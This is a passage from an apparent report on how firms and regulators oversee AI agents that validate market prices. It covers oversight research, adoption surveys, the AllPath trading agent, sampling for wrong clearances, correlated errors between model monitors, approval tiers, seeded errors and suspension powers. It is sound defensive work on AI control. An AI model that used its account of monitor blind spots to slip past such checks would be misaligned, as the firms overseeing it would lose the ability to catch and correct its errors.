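In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms, and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. If reviewers can't reliably correct an algorithm, requiring a review doesn't make it safe, but does make it easier to defend, because an agency can point to the reviewer when anyone objects. Oversight can thus legitimise a flawed system that might otherwise have been rejected, and shift responsibility from the people who chose the system to those who operate it.

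The same could happen in a valuation team. A risk committee might refuse to approve an agent that gets 5 per cent of prices wrong, then accept the same agent once the proposal adds that "an analyst approves every conclusion". If nobody has measured how many errors the analyst catches, the committee has no evidence that this review works.

The main reply is that oversight can work under the right conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) lists four: the overseer needs enough power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, control over their own attention and behaviour, and intentions that fit the role. An analyst with 72 seconds per alert and only the agent's note to read lacks at least the relevant information. The experiments offer some support for this reply, since people performed better when they decided first and when targets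 were planted.

Green would allow agencies to rely on human oversight if they first showed that the algorithm is appropriate and that the planned oversight is likely to work, and then opened their case to public review. So the disagreement is largely about the burden of proof. Green would presume that a review does not work until there is evidence that it does, whereas many policies are based on the presumption that it works.

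For price checks, Green's presumption seems the better one, mainly because a firm can test it at reasonable cost. A fund manager can plant wrong prices, and later trades will show whether some of the real ones were right, whereas an agency that decides who receives a benefit may never learn which decisions were wrong. Such tests are weaker for unfamiliar errors. Becker and colleagues' students did not improve on targets that nobody had planted, so good results on known errors would not prove that analysts can catch a new kind of mistake after a model update. Having a human reviewer is therefore a poor reason to approve an agent that would otherwise be unacceptable.

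### How far the results apply to market data staff

The evidence on automation bias probably carries over best to market data review, because it comes from many kinds of work and includes experts. The low-prevalence effect is less certain to carry over, because students searching a cluttered display can miss a target by never looking at it, while an alert shows the analyst a single price. But in both tasks, people expect nothing to be wrong. An analyst who has approved 300 correct conclusions in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct too, and may stop checking sooner. Firms should still not use the experiments' miss rates, such as 30 per cent for targets that appear once in a hundred images, in their own calculations.

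Auditors are the closest match in training and subject matter. Like valuation analysts, they work with uncertain values and conflicting evidence. But the experiments with auditors measured how much weight they gave to AI evidence on a single estimate. They did not cover hundreds of approvals a day, where boredom and volume become factors.

Analysts also have some advantages over the people in most of these experiments. They can look up the issuer's other bonds or ask a dealer, and a trade in the bond may reveal a serious pricing error within days. But experiment participants know they are being watched and usually take part for only an hour or so, while an analyst does the same job for years, with a valuation deadline every evening.

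A firm with a large enough team could run its own experiment. It could randomly assign alerts, some with planted errors, to two versions of the review screen. One would show the agent's explanation immediately, and the other would show only the prices, dates and sources until the analyst had recorded a view. If analysts caught 60 per cent of planted errors with the first version and 80 per cent with the second, about 80 planted errors per version would usually be enough to detect the difference. The firm should also count how often analysts rejected correct prices with each version, since a screen that made them suspicious of everything would also lead them to catch more planted errors.

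## Surveys and deployed systems

The weaknesses of human review matter more as more firms let agents act and rely on people to catch the mistakes. The best evidence on this for the UK is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth survey with the FCA. The two regulators published it on 26 October 2026. In total, 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies responded, and 105 completed the full version, which included detailed questions about agents.

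### What UK firms let agents do

Of the 196 firms, 86 per cent used AI. Of the 105, 80 per cent had deployed agents and another 14 per cent planned to within a year, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). A firm could report more than one degree of autonomy. The price-check examples below are illustrations and do not come from the survey.

| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms | Number of firms (approximate) | What this could mean for a price check |
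|---|---|---|---|
| Support a decision | 80% | 84 | An analyst reads the agent's note and accepts or rejects the price |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% | 48 | The agent clears moves below 2 per cent and passes on the rest |
| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 | The agent must ask if it has no second price dated today |
| Act with little human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 | The agent clears any alert and releases the price |

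The 2 per cent at the bottom represents about two firms. It may also understate how many agents work with little human control, because the categories describe what an agent is allowed to do. A firm would report decision support whether its analysts investigate every alert or approve 400 conclusions a day.

Agents for office productivity and coding were the most common. DIGIT reported that at most 9 per cent of firms expected agents to carry out trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, even including plans for the coming year. A validation agent does none of these things, but it can still change the price at which investors buy and sell a fund.

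Firms had stronger controls before deployment than afterwards. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 94 per cent had firm-wide AI policies and 84 per cent had a central forum for AI governance or model risk. Human approval and checks on vendors were also common. But DIGIT found that only about half reported ongoing monitoring and about half reported periodic reviews.

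In late 2025 the Bank of England held three discussions with banks and insurers, which it described in its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026). Participants thought agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what AI systems can do. That may be the right direction, but if a firm stops having people approve agents' conclusions before it has built the monitoring, it will have neither human approval nor monitoring to catch errors.

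Firms also know less about the AI they buy. 77 per cent relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, but only 24 per cent did for other companies' systems. The Bank and the FCA found that 81 per cent relied on vendors' assurances and contracts for the most important external systems. After the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, managers shouldn't assume that this practice is reasonable because it is common.

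### Comparing the survey with 2024

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 75 per cent of firms were using AI, compared with 58 per cent in 2022. The regulators warn that both the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the two surveys, so the difference may not reflect growth in adoption alone.

The 2024 survey covered 118 firms, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. Berchem (2026) wrote in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* that the survey was open in July 2026 and that all firms were encouraged to take part. Firms with something to report may have been keener to respond.

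A change in the mix of firms surveyed could account for the whole increase. If 95 per cent of large firms and 65 per cent of small ones use AI, a survey in which a third of respondents are large would show 75 per cent using it. If 70 per cent of respondents were large, it would show 86 per cent, even though no firm had changed its practice. AI use probably did rise, but the size of the rise is uncertain.

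Foundation models (large general-purpose models) made up 17 per cent of reported "use cases" in 2024, and generative AI made up 56 per cent of reported systems in 2026. The units differ because one system can have several uses, but a gap this large probably reflects real growth. The ten respondents with the most systems accounted for 43 per cent of the 2026 total, so the percentages for systems partly describe what a few large firms do.

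### Why surveys of agents disagree

Other surveys from 2026 give very different figures for agents.

The Hong Kong Securities and Futures Commission surveyed 20 large financial groups and 78 of their licensed local companies in July and August, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業*. The Hong Kong Institute for Monetary and Financial Research surveyed financial institutions and technology firms between January and July, according to Zhou's *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc* (2026). CIO Dive reported figures from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* summarised a global survey.

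| Survey | Agents in use | Earlier stages |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA | 80% | 14% plan to deploy within a year |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 62% | – |
| Hong Kong regulator | 30% | 25% piloting |
| Global survey | About 21% beyond the pilot stage | Over half already experimenting |
| Hong Kong research institute | 13% | 56% plan to introduce them |

The figures differ partly because the surveys measure different stages of adoption. A firm trying out one agent would count towards "over half" in the global survey but not towards the 21 per cent. The surveys also had different respondents. The Hong Kong regulator chose large groups, which may be why its figure is more than twice the research institute's, even though both surveys took place in the same city at about the same time.

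Survey figures also depend on what counts as an agent and what counts as autonomy. Most large firms probably have an agent if coding assistants count, but far fewer do if the system must choose its own steps and act on the result. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 93 per cent of firms with agents, or about 58 per cent of all the firms surveyed, gave them autonomy. The UK figure is 2 per cent, but it would be at least 46 per cent if acting within predefined rules also counted as autonomy.

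The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) describes an industry moving from older machine learning towards generative AI and agents. Its survey respondents reported wider use of these newer systems than of supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 53 per cent of industry respondents spent less than $100,000 a year on AI but still rated their own maturity in generative and agentic AI as high. This is possible because ready-made products can be cheap, but it's doubtful that many firms on such a budget have also tested how often their agents are wrong.

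None of these percentages shows how many valuation teams use agents to check prices. The Hong Kong regulator's respondents mainly used agents to retrieve data, draft text, write software and run operational workflows, with some use in trading. The regulator wants people to remain accountable throughout, with clear limits on what an agent may access and do. It would match controls to an agent's permissions and potential impact rather than require human approval of every output.

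### Data checks at central banks

Central banks began using machine learning to check reported data before language-model agents existed. In *Improving data quality and closing data gaps with machine learning* (2017), Tobias Cagala of Germany's central bank trained a model on statisticians' past decisions about which records of banks' securities holdings were wrong. The model estimated the probability of an error in each new record, so staff could check the records most likely to be wrong first.

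This uses experience that would otherwise go unrecorded, but the model also learns to overlook the errors that statisticians overlooked. If they had never questioned prices that wrongly included accrued interest, the model would treat such prices as normal.

The Bank of Italy tried a method that depends less on past human decisions. In *Quality checks on granular banking data* (2020), Zambuto, Buzzi and colleagues described a model that uses each bank's characteristics to calculate a plausible range for its figures. They tested it on the number of debit cards banks had issued, and asked the banks about the figures that fell outside the range. This uncovered errors that the standard checks had missed, with few false alarms.

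Asking the bank is a strong test because the bank has records the model didn't have, but it measures only false alarms. To estimate missed errors, the central bank would also have to ask about some figures that looked normal.

In both cases the model flags suspect records and people find out what is wrong with them. Exchanges, clearing houses and data vendors have published much less about how well their own checks work. A vendor has little commercial reason to tell customers how often its prices are wrong.

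### The FCA's market first responder

The FCA is developing an AI agent, a "market first responder", meant to supervise around 9,000 small firms that report wholesale market transactions, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). This fits the Mills Review's recommendation, as summarised by WealthBriefing, that the FCA build and adopt an "AI-enabled agentic supervisory model".

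The FCA already runs fixed checks on incoming reports. The agent is still in development, so there is no record yet of how well it supervises.

The case for using an agent to review firms' reports is mostly about staff time. If a supervisor spent two hours a year on each firm's reports, 9,000 firms would take 18,000 hours, or about 11 full-time staff. Small firms probably get little individual attention now, so an agent that found even half of the serious problems could be an improvement.

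The name suggests that the agent would look at a problem first and then call in a person, but the FCA does not appear to have published where the agent's role would end, including whether it could write to a firm itself or only suggest that a supervisor do so. The FCA also doesn't appear to have published any error rates, or said whether people would recheck firms that the agent considers fine. Without those rechecks, the FCA would learn about false alarms from firms that complain but would hear very little about problems the agent missed.

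### When the regulator's agent is wrong

Suppose the agent wrongly concludes that a small broker has reported hundreds of trades at the wrong price. If the FCA sends a query, the broker can answer with its own trade records and a supervisor can drop the matter, but the broker still loses several days of staff time. It would lose less if the query listed the disputed reports and the evidence against each one, because a general warning about "anomalies" could force it to check all its reports.

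A formal penalty is harder to impose by mistake. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the people who decide to issue a warning or decision notice must include someone who was not directly involved in establishing the evidence. The broker can also challenge the penalty before an independent tribunal. However, the first safeguard would be weak if the decision-makers read only the agent's summary, as the panel in Park's demonstration did.

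The broker would struggle to recover its costs. The Act protects the FCA from claims for damages unless it acted in bad faith or breached human rights law. The broker could complain, and then go to an independent commissioner, who can recommend a payment but can't force the FCA to make one.

A wrong clearance may do more harm because nobody has a reason to challenge it. The broker must report accurately whether or not the FCA notices an error, so it can't defend itself by saying the agent didn't flag one. If the error is found three years later, the broker may have to correct three years of reports. Meanwhile, the FCA may have missed market abuse because the reported price or time of a trade was wrong, and the investors who lost money would have almost no claim against the regulator.

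The FCA is responsible for its agent, but in a weaker sense than a firm is for its own. In a statement on 30 October 2026 about agents that act for consumers, the FCA and three other UK regulators said that an agent's autonomy doesn't reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. The FCA should be willing to apply this principle to itself. It could name an official who answers for the first responder, recheck a random sample of the firms the agent cleared, and publish the results.

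### Human approval and automatic checks in AllPath

A much smaller project has published far more about how its agent and human overseer behaved. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a personal trading agent that has run since August 2026 on a paper account, which follows live prices without risking money. Each night the agent reviews the day and proposes changes to its own trading rules. Zhang, an author of the paper, is also the operator who approves or rejects the proposals.

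For the first two and a half weeks, every change from the nightly review needed Zhang's approval. Zhang accepted four of the six changes the agent proposed. For the next five weeks, these changes took effect automatically if they passed software checks. The agent made 56 changes this way, and the checks rejected none.

The software confirmed that the strategy file had not changed since the agent read it, that the version number had gone up, and that the agent had not altered its own permissions or switched a strategy on or off. These checks are useful, but none tests whether a trading rule is sensible, so the absence of rejections is not evidence that the rules were good. Similarly, a timeliness check would have passed the bond price of 89.40 because it had today's date.

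Zhang later removed 11 of the 19 rules that the agent had added on its own. Four of the 11 were the same rule, which the agent had added to four strategies on one night and Zhang removed from all four on one day. If those four are counted as one rule, Zhang removed 8 of 16. Zhang notes that a removal doesn't prove the rule was wrong, because an operator may remove a rule for other reasons.

The two rejections show more clearly what a person added. After prices rose, the agent wanted to buy closer to the current price. Zhang thought semiconductor shares move in cycles and preferred to wait. The proposals had passed every software check, and the disagreement was about the market. A price check usually has a right answer, so an analyst's opinion matters less there.

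One operator's report can show that a person sometimes rejects what automatic checks accept, but not which arrangement is safer, because the two periods came one after the other in different market conditions and Zhang did not report the account's returns. During the automatic period, Zhang still reviewed changes proposed in chat and accepted 53 of 57. Those proposals came out of conversations with Zhang, so they aren't a fair comparison with changes the agent proposed alone.

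Zhang took a median of 8.8 hours to decide on the first six proposals, and the slowest decision, over a weekend, took more than three days. A fund that publishes its value every evening could not wait that long. When changes took effect automatically, Zhang took a median of eight days to remove an unwanted rule. A fund would have published five or six daily values in that time.

Some of AllPath's problems were data errors like those in a valuation system. In one strategy, position limits were percentages but the target was a decimal, so a limit of 12 was compared with values like 0.2 and could never stop a purchase. The agent found this itself, and Zhang approved the correction. This is a good example of the kind of error a validation agent can catch, because every number looked reasonable on its own.

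Zhang found other errors by hand. Four strategies went unmonitored for days with their stop-losses (orders to sell if the price falls too far) switched off, while every screen showed them as normal. Later, the broker's system returned a success message without an order number, and AllPath recorded trades that had never happened. No automatic check caught either problem, and Zhang noticed the second while reading the journal of trades.

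Zhang usually fixed problems by changing what the screen showed. Unmonitored strategies now carry a permanent label. When an order awaits approval, the screen shows the current price and how far it has moved since the agent made its proposal. A valuation team could copy this. If vendor B had sent a new quote of 98.40 while the bond alert was waiting in the queue, the analyst should have seen it next to the agent's note.

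Zhang's review was easier because the agent made only about 11 automatic changes a week, few enough for one attentive person to check them all. A valuation team with 2,000 alerts a month gets about 460 a week and would have to choose which of the cleared alerts to recheck.

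## How to arrange human review, with a worked calculation

A firm that can't recheck every alert its agent clears has to decide how many to recheck and which ones, and a calculation helps with both. In this example, an invented financial group runs funds and a trading desk. It receives 2,000,000 prices and trade records a day, of which 0.1 per cent, or 2,000, are wrong.

### Errors and working hours

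The group's detector (the rules and statistical models that raise alerts) catches 95 per cent of the wrong records and also flags 0.5 per cent of the good ones. An agent investigates every alert. It dismisses 90 per cent of the false alarms, but also wrongly dismisses 5 per cent of the real errors it investigates. It escalates the rest to analysts, who spend five minutes on each.

| | Without the agent | With the agent |
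|---|---|---|
| Alerts for analysts | 11,890 | 2,804 |
| Real errors among them | 1,900 (16%) | 1,805 (64%) |
| Hours of review a day | 991 | 234 |
| Errors that never reach an analyst | 100 | 195 |

The agent saves 757 hours a day, the work of about 95 people, and lets through 95 more errors, or one for about every eight hours saved.

These figures assume that analysts never make mistakes. If they approve 20 per cent of the real errors they see, the group misses 480 errors a day without the agent and 556 with it. In 361 of those 556 cases, the detector and the agent handled the error correctly and an analyst then approved it, so the analysts are the weakest part of this system.

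The group could therefore spend some of the saved time on better review. Analysts would make up for the agent's mistakes if they caught just over 84 per cent of the errors they saw, instead of 80. At ten minutes an alert, the escalated queue would take 467 hours, still less than half the original workload. If the extra time raised detection to 90 per cent, total misses would fall to about 376, compared with 480 without an agent. But analysts would need to use the extra time to get new evidence, such as a dealer's quote, since delay alone did little in the experiments on visual search.

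### How to find the agent's wrong clearances

Analysts who review only escalated alerts will see the agent's 999 false alarms but not the 95 errors it wrongly cleared, so they may conclude that the agent is too cautious.

Suppose a software update makes the agent worse, so that it now clears 15 per cent of real errors, or 285 a day. The queue shrinks from 2,804 alerts to 2,614, which saves another 16 hours. The share of real errors in the queue falls only from 64 to 62 per cent. A manager who sees only the queue would think the agent had become slightly more efficient.

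Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. If only patients with a positive scan get the definitive test, the scan will seem to detect more of the disease than it really does, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*. One remedy, proposed in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, is to give the definitive test to a random sample of people who tested negative. This may put a patient through an unnecessary procedure, but checking a bond price takes only a few more minutes and perhaps a phone call.

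The agent cleared 9,086 alerts, 95 of them wrongly, or about one in 96. If analysts recheck 300 clearances at random, each wrong one has a 3.3 per cent chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample misses all 95 is 0.967 to the power of 95, or about 4 per cent. The sample has a 96 per cent chance of containing at least one real error, and on average it contains three. Rechecking it takes 25 hours at five minutes per alert. If analysts recognise only 80 per cent of the errors in the sample, they will find fewer.

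Even if a sample contains no errors, the true error rate may be above zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a formula for surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. If it has not happened in n operations, its highest plausible rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because an event with a rate of 3/n has only about a 5 per cent chance of not occurring in n cases.

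Even after 300 correct clearances in a row, the agent's true error rate could still be 1 per cent, which is about 91 wrong clearances a day. To show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, analysts would need 3,000 correct clearances in a row. They could collect these over ten days, provided the agent stayed the same. The count has to start again whenever the agent gets a new prompt, tool or model.

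A daily sample is also too small to measure the error rate precisely. If analysts find three errors in 300, the true number of wrong clearances that day could be from about 20 to 260. If they have found 63 errors after 20 days, the range narrows to between 70 and 120 a day.

The group can find more errors with the same number of reviews by sampling some kinds of alert more heavily. Suppose 1,000 of the cleared alerts had no second price from the same day, and these contain 60 of the 95 errors. A simple sample of 300 would include about 33 of these alerts and find two of their errors. If analysts instead took 150 from these 1,000 and 150 from the rest, they would find nine. The group must then calculate a separate error rate for each kind of alert, because the combined sample would show an error rate three times the agent's true rate.

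Analysts should check sampled clearances the same way as escalated alerts. If they call a dealer about the escalated ones but only reread the agent's note on the sampled ones, they will probably miss most of the agent's mistakes. Blind sampling would be best, with the 300 mixed into the main queue and the agent's conclusions hidden until the analyst has recorded a view. Mixing them in also means that analysts look for errors in a queue where more than half the records are wrong, instead of in a separate pile where only one in 96 is.

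Sampling can't find the detector's own 100 misses in the same way, because they are spread over nearly two million unmarked records. Analysts would have to check almost 60,000 of those records to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one miss. Comparing whole feeds with another source, or watching for later trades at very different prices, is more practical.

### What a second agent adds

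The group could have a second agent check every clearance, and release a record only if both agents accept it. If each agent misses 5 per cent of errors and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 0.25 per cent. Wrong clearances would fall from 95 to about five.

But agents that use similar models and read the same evidence tend to fail on the same records. The correlation between their errors measures this tendency. It is 0 if the errors coincide only by chance and 1 if they always coincide. When two agents have the same error rate p and a correlation r, both are wrong with probability p² + r × p × (1 − p). With an error rate of 5 per cent and a correlation of 0.5, this is 2.6 per cent, or about 50 wrong clearances a day.

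An error correlation of 0.5 is realistic for current models, at least on some tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models from three companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. In a wider comparison of leading models, the average correlation was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three Google models, so using models from different companies made little difference.

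*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the nine provided about as much information as two independent judges. Even when they all agreed, they were wrong about 9 per cent of the time. People often disagree about these judgements too, so the result may be too pessimistic for prices, which usually have a right answer.

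Agreement on a specific correction is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. Two agents that both replace 89.40 with the same number may therefore have made the same mistake.

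A person's errors may overlap less with an agent's than another AI's would. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human range is for correlation between people, not between a person and an AI, so the 0.2 for an analyst in this table is a guess.

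| Second checker | Misses alone | Correlation with the first agent | Wrong clearances a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 95 |
| Equally good agent, independent | 5% | 0 | 5 |
| Equally good agent, similar failures | 5% | 0.5 | 50 |
| Weaker agent, different failures | 15% | 0.07 | 25 |
| Analyst who decides first | 20% | 0.2 | 52 |

The weaker agent does better than the equally good one because it fails on different records. The 0.07 is the correlation Hossain and colleagues found between leading models and smaller, less accurate ones. But a weaker agent would probably also reject more good records, which would lengthen the queue.

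The analyst in the table does no better than a similar agent. An analyst who calls a dealer does better, because the new evidence reduces both the miss rate and the correlation. An analyst who reads the agent's note first probably does worse than the one in the table.

A second agent can still be worth having. If the agents' false alarms also have a correlation of 0.5, requiring both agents to agree before clearing an alert would add about 495 alerts to the queue, or 41 hours of review, and prevent 45 wrong clearances. That is less than an hour per wrong clearance prevented, compared with eight hours if analysts reviewed everything. However, the group might expect only five errors, stop sampling, and never find out that there are 50.

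### Tiers, triggers and deadlines

The group can decide which clearances need approval by looking at how much money is at stake and whether it can undo the effects of using a wrong record. It can recalculate an internal risk figure the next morning, but once investors have bought and sold at a fund's published price, it has to work out who lost money and compensate them.

| Tier | Example | What the agent may do | What people do |
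|---|---|---|---|
| High: a large loss that is hard to undo | A large holding in a fund, or a price behind a margin call | Propose a conclusion | Approve it before use |
| Middle: a large loss that is easy to undo, or a small one that is hard to undo | An internal risk figure, or a small holding in a fund | Clear alerts, but only propose corrections | Recheck one clearance in ten |
| Low: a small loss that is easy to undo | A chart for internal research | Clear alerts and make routine corrections | Recheck a small random sample |

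The tier should depend on every use of a price. A price used in both a chart and a margin call belongs in the high tier.

Suppose 500 of the 9,086 clearances are in the high tier, 2,000 in the middle and 6,586 in the low. Analysts approve all 500, and recheck 200 from the middle tier and 100 from the low. With the 2,804 escalated alerts, this makes 3,604 reviews a day, or 300 hours of work. The group needs 38 analysts, instead of 124 without an agent.

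The deadline affects staffing as much as the number of reviews does. If prices arrive at 17:00 and the funds publish their values at 21:00, finishing all 3,604 reviews in time would require 75 analysts. But only the high-tier reviews have to be finished by then. If 600 of the escalated alerts are also in that tier, there are 1,100 urgent reviews, which 23 analysts can finish in four hours. They should start with the largest potential losses, so that any urgent reviews left at 20:55 involve the smallest ones. The system can mark the other prices as unconfirmed, and analysts can review them the next day.

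Within each tier, the group can add triggers that require approval when the evidence is weak, such as when there is no second price from the same day. It should first test each trigger on past alerts, including those from a very volatile day. A trigger that stops 500 clearances on a normal evening might stop 3,000 in a crash, and reviewing those alone would take 63 analysts. The group has to decide beforehand whether, in that case, to publish late, call in more staff or relax the trigger. If it relaxes the trigger, someone outside the valuation team should agree. The change should also expire automatically, since emergency changes can stay in place for years, as Citigroup's threshold of March 2020 did for at least two.

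### Approval before use or monitoring after use

Approval takes the same time whether the agent is right or wrong. Of the 500 clearances in the high tier, about 495 are right, so analysts delay 495 good prices to look for five bad ones. If all 1,100 urgent alerts arrive together, the average price waits about two hours.

The group can estimate when human approval is worthwhile. Suppose an analyst costs £60 an hour, so a five-minute review costs £5. One clearance in 96 is wrong, and the analyst catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones. Approval pays for itself if a wrong clearance would cost more than about £600. If the delay also costs £20 a record, for example because a trader has to hedge later, the threshold rises to about £3,000.

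The cost of a wrong clearance is usually much smaller than the pricing error. The bond was misvalued by 900,000, but compensation for investors came to about 27,000, which is still many times the break-even figure.

The quality of the evidence changes the result more than the delay does. If 6 per cent of clearances without a second current price are wrong, approval is worthwhile for any potential loss above roughly £100. If four independent vendors agree and only one clearance in 10,000 is wrong, that threshold rises to over £60,000. A trigger based only on potential loss would therefore send analysts many reliable prices where the potential loss is large, and let through doubtful prices where it is small.

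Monitoring after use causes no delay, but the group bears any harm done before someone notices an error, and has to trace every system and customer that received the wrong price. Rechecking one in ten of the middle tier's clearances finds only about two of the roughly 21 wrong ones each day. Monitoring mainly helps the group measure how often its agent is wrong and whether it is getting worse. This is enough for an internal chart, but a fund that cannot tolerate a single large error needs approval before use.

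If an analyst hasn't decided on a high-tier price by 21:00, the system should apply its preset default and list the price as undecided, not approved.

### Who may correct a record

Correcting a record is riskier than clearing it. If an agent wrongly clears a price of 89.40, the fund still has the vendor's number and can question it, but if the agent changes the price to 88.40, the fund holds a number that nobody supplied.

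Outside the low tier, the agent should therefore only propose corrections. The approver should not be a trader or portfolio manager whose results depend on the price. For the largest corrections, a second analyst could look up the price without seeing the proposed value, because two people who read the same proposal are not very independent.

Written instructions are not enough to enforce this. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, advise firms to distinguish what an agent's system access allows from what the agent is authorized to do, and to add technical safeguards such as permissions and approval gates. If an agent's instructions forbid it to change fund prices but its login allows it, the agent could still change them after misreading an instruction.

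### What the log must hold

A good log lets someone who wasn't there work out what happened and undo it.

| Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The original record and its arrival time | Reversing a correction |
| A copy of each source as the agent saw it, with its date and original publisher | Checking evidence that may since have changed |
| All searches and tool calls, including those that found nothing | Showing whether the agent looked for evidence against its conclusion |
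| Every run, with the versions of the model and instructions | Finding all records that a faulty version handled |
| The tier, the triggers that applied and the result of each | Showing why a person did or did not see the alert |
| What the reviewer saw, their first view, their decision and the time of each | Judging the quality of the review |
| Every system and customer that received the price | Correcting the damage |

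With 11,890 alerts a day, the group creates about three million entries a year, and nobody will read most of them. The entries need separate, searchable fields so an analyst can find every price an agent cleared without a second current source. The agent should be able to add to the log but not edit it.

The reasons an agent gives for a conclusion may not be what led to it. Payzun and colleagues suggest replaying a case with one part changed. For the misvalued bond, the group could run the alert again without the news headline. If the agent still cleared 89.40, the headline was probably not the main cause, and the group should look for another. The group would need to repeat the test a few times to be sure.

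The FSB's June draft recommends looking at which tools and data an agent uses, because a change may show that it is doing more than its task requires. For example, an agent that checks bond prices has no reason to open customer records.

### How to tell whether review is real

Approval rates are a poor measure of how well analysts review. A perfect analyst would approve about 99 per cent of the high-tier clearances, and an analyst who read none of them would approve 100 per cent. With 50 clearances a day, the perfect analyst would have nothing to reject on about six days in ten.

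The FSB's draft sensibly tells firms to investigate people who always approve an agent's recommendations. In this group, though, a week of approvals would be very little evidence of whether someone is reading what they approve. Planted, or seeded, errors would reveal this much sooner, because someone who reads nothing will approve them all.

A control team, not the valuation team, should choose the seeds and keep the list secret. The list should include errors from the group's own history and some that are new to the detector and agent. Software must remove every seed before the deadline, whatever the analyst decides, or the group may use its own fake price to value a fund.

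Some seeded errors should enter with the vendors' data, so that they test the whole system. In this example, of every 100 seeded errors, the detector would catch 95, the agent would escalate about 90, and the analysts would stop 72.

Results for a single analyst are imprecise. If an analyst catches 40 of 50 seeds, their true detection rate could be anywhere from 66 to 90 per cent. A manager can use these results to notice an analyst who catches almost nothing, but not to rank two careful ones.

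The group should also count how often analysts reject correct records. Other useful measures are how often an analyst abandons a correct first judgment after reading the agent's note, how many decisions include new evidence, and how many approvals come in the ten minutes before the deadline. A rush at the end usually means there are too many alerts or too few people.

The FSB's draft also recommends rewarding the quality of oversight decisions. An analyst paid by the number of alerts closed has a reason to approve quickly. Rewarding analysts for catching seeded errors and accepting good records would be better, with the people who set staffing levels responsible for speed.

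### Power to stop the agent

Any analyst on duty should be able to suspend the agent without asking the manager whose deadline depends on it. Restarting it should require approval from both the head of valuation and the control team. The group might also suspend only some of the agent's functions, such as making corrections or clearing one vendor's prices.

It helps to decide in advance how many wrong clearances will lead the group to suspend the agent. The daily sample of 300 normally contains about three. If analysts recognise every error and the group suspends the agent whenever they find nine or more in a daily sample, it will suspend a normal agent about once a year. If the agent's miss rate triples from 5 to 15 per cent, the group will suspend it on the first day a little over half the time, and within two days about four times in five. Suspension will take longer if analysts overlook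 some errors, so the group should set the limit using the detection rate it has measured with seeds.

All 11,890 alerts go to people once the agent stops. The 38 analysts can review about 3,600 a day, which covers the 1,100 most urgent but leaves about 8,300 undecided. If nobody has planned for this, the manager will face great pressure to restart the agent before anyone has found the fault. The group could decide in advance which of the undecided prices to carry forward and which customers to warn, then switch the agent off for a day every few months to test the plan.
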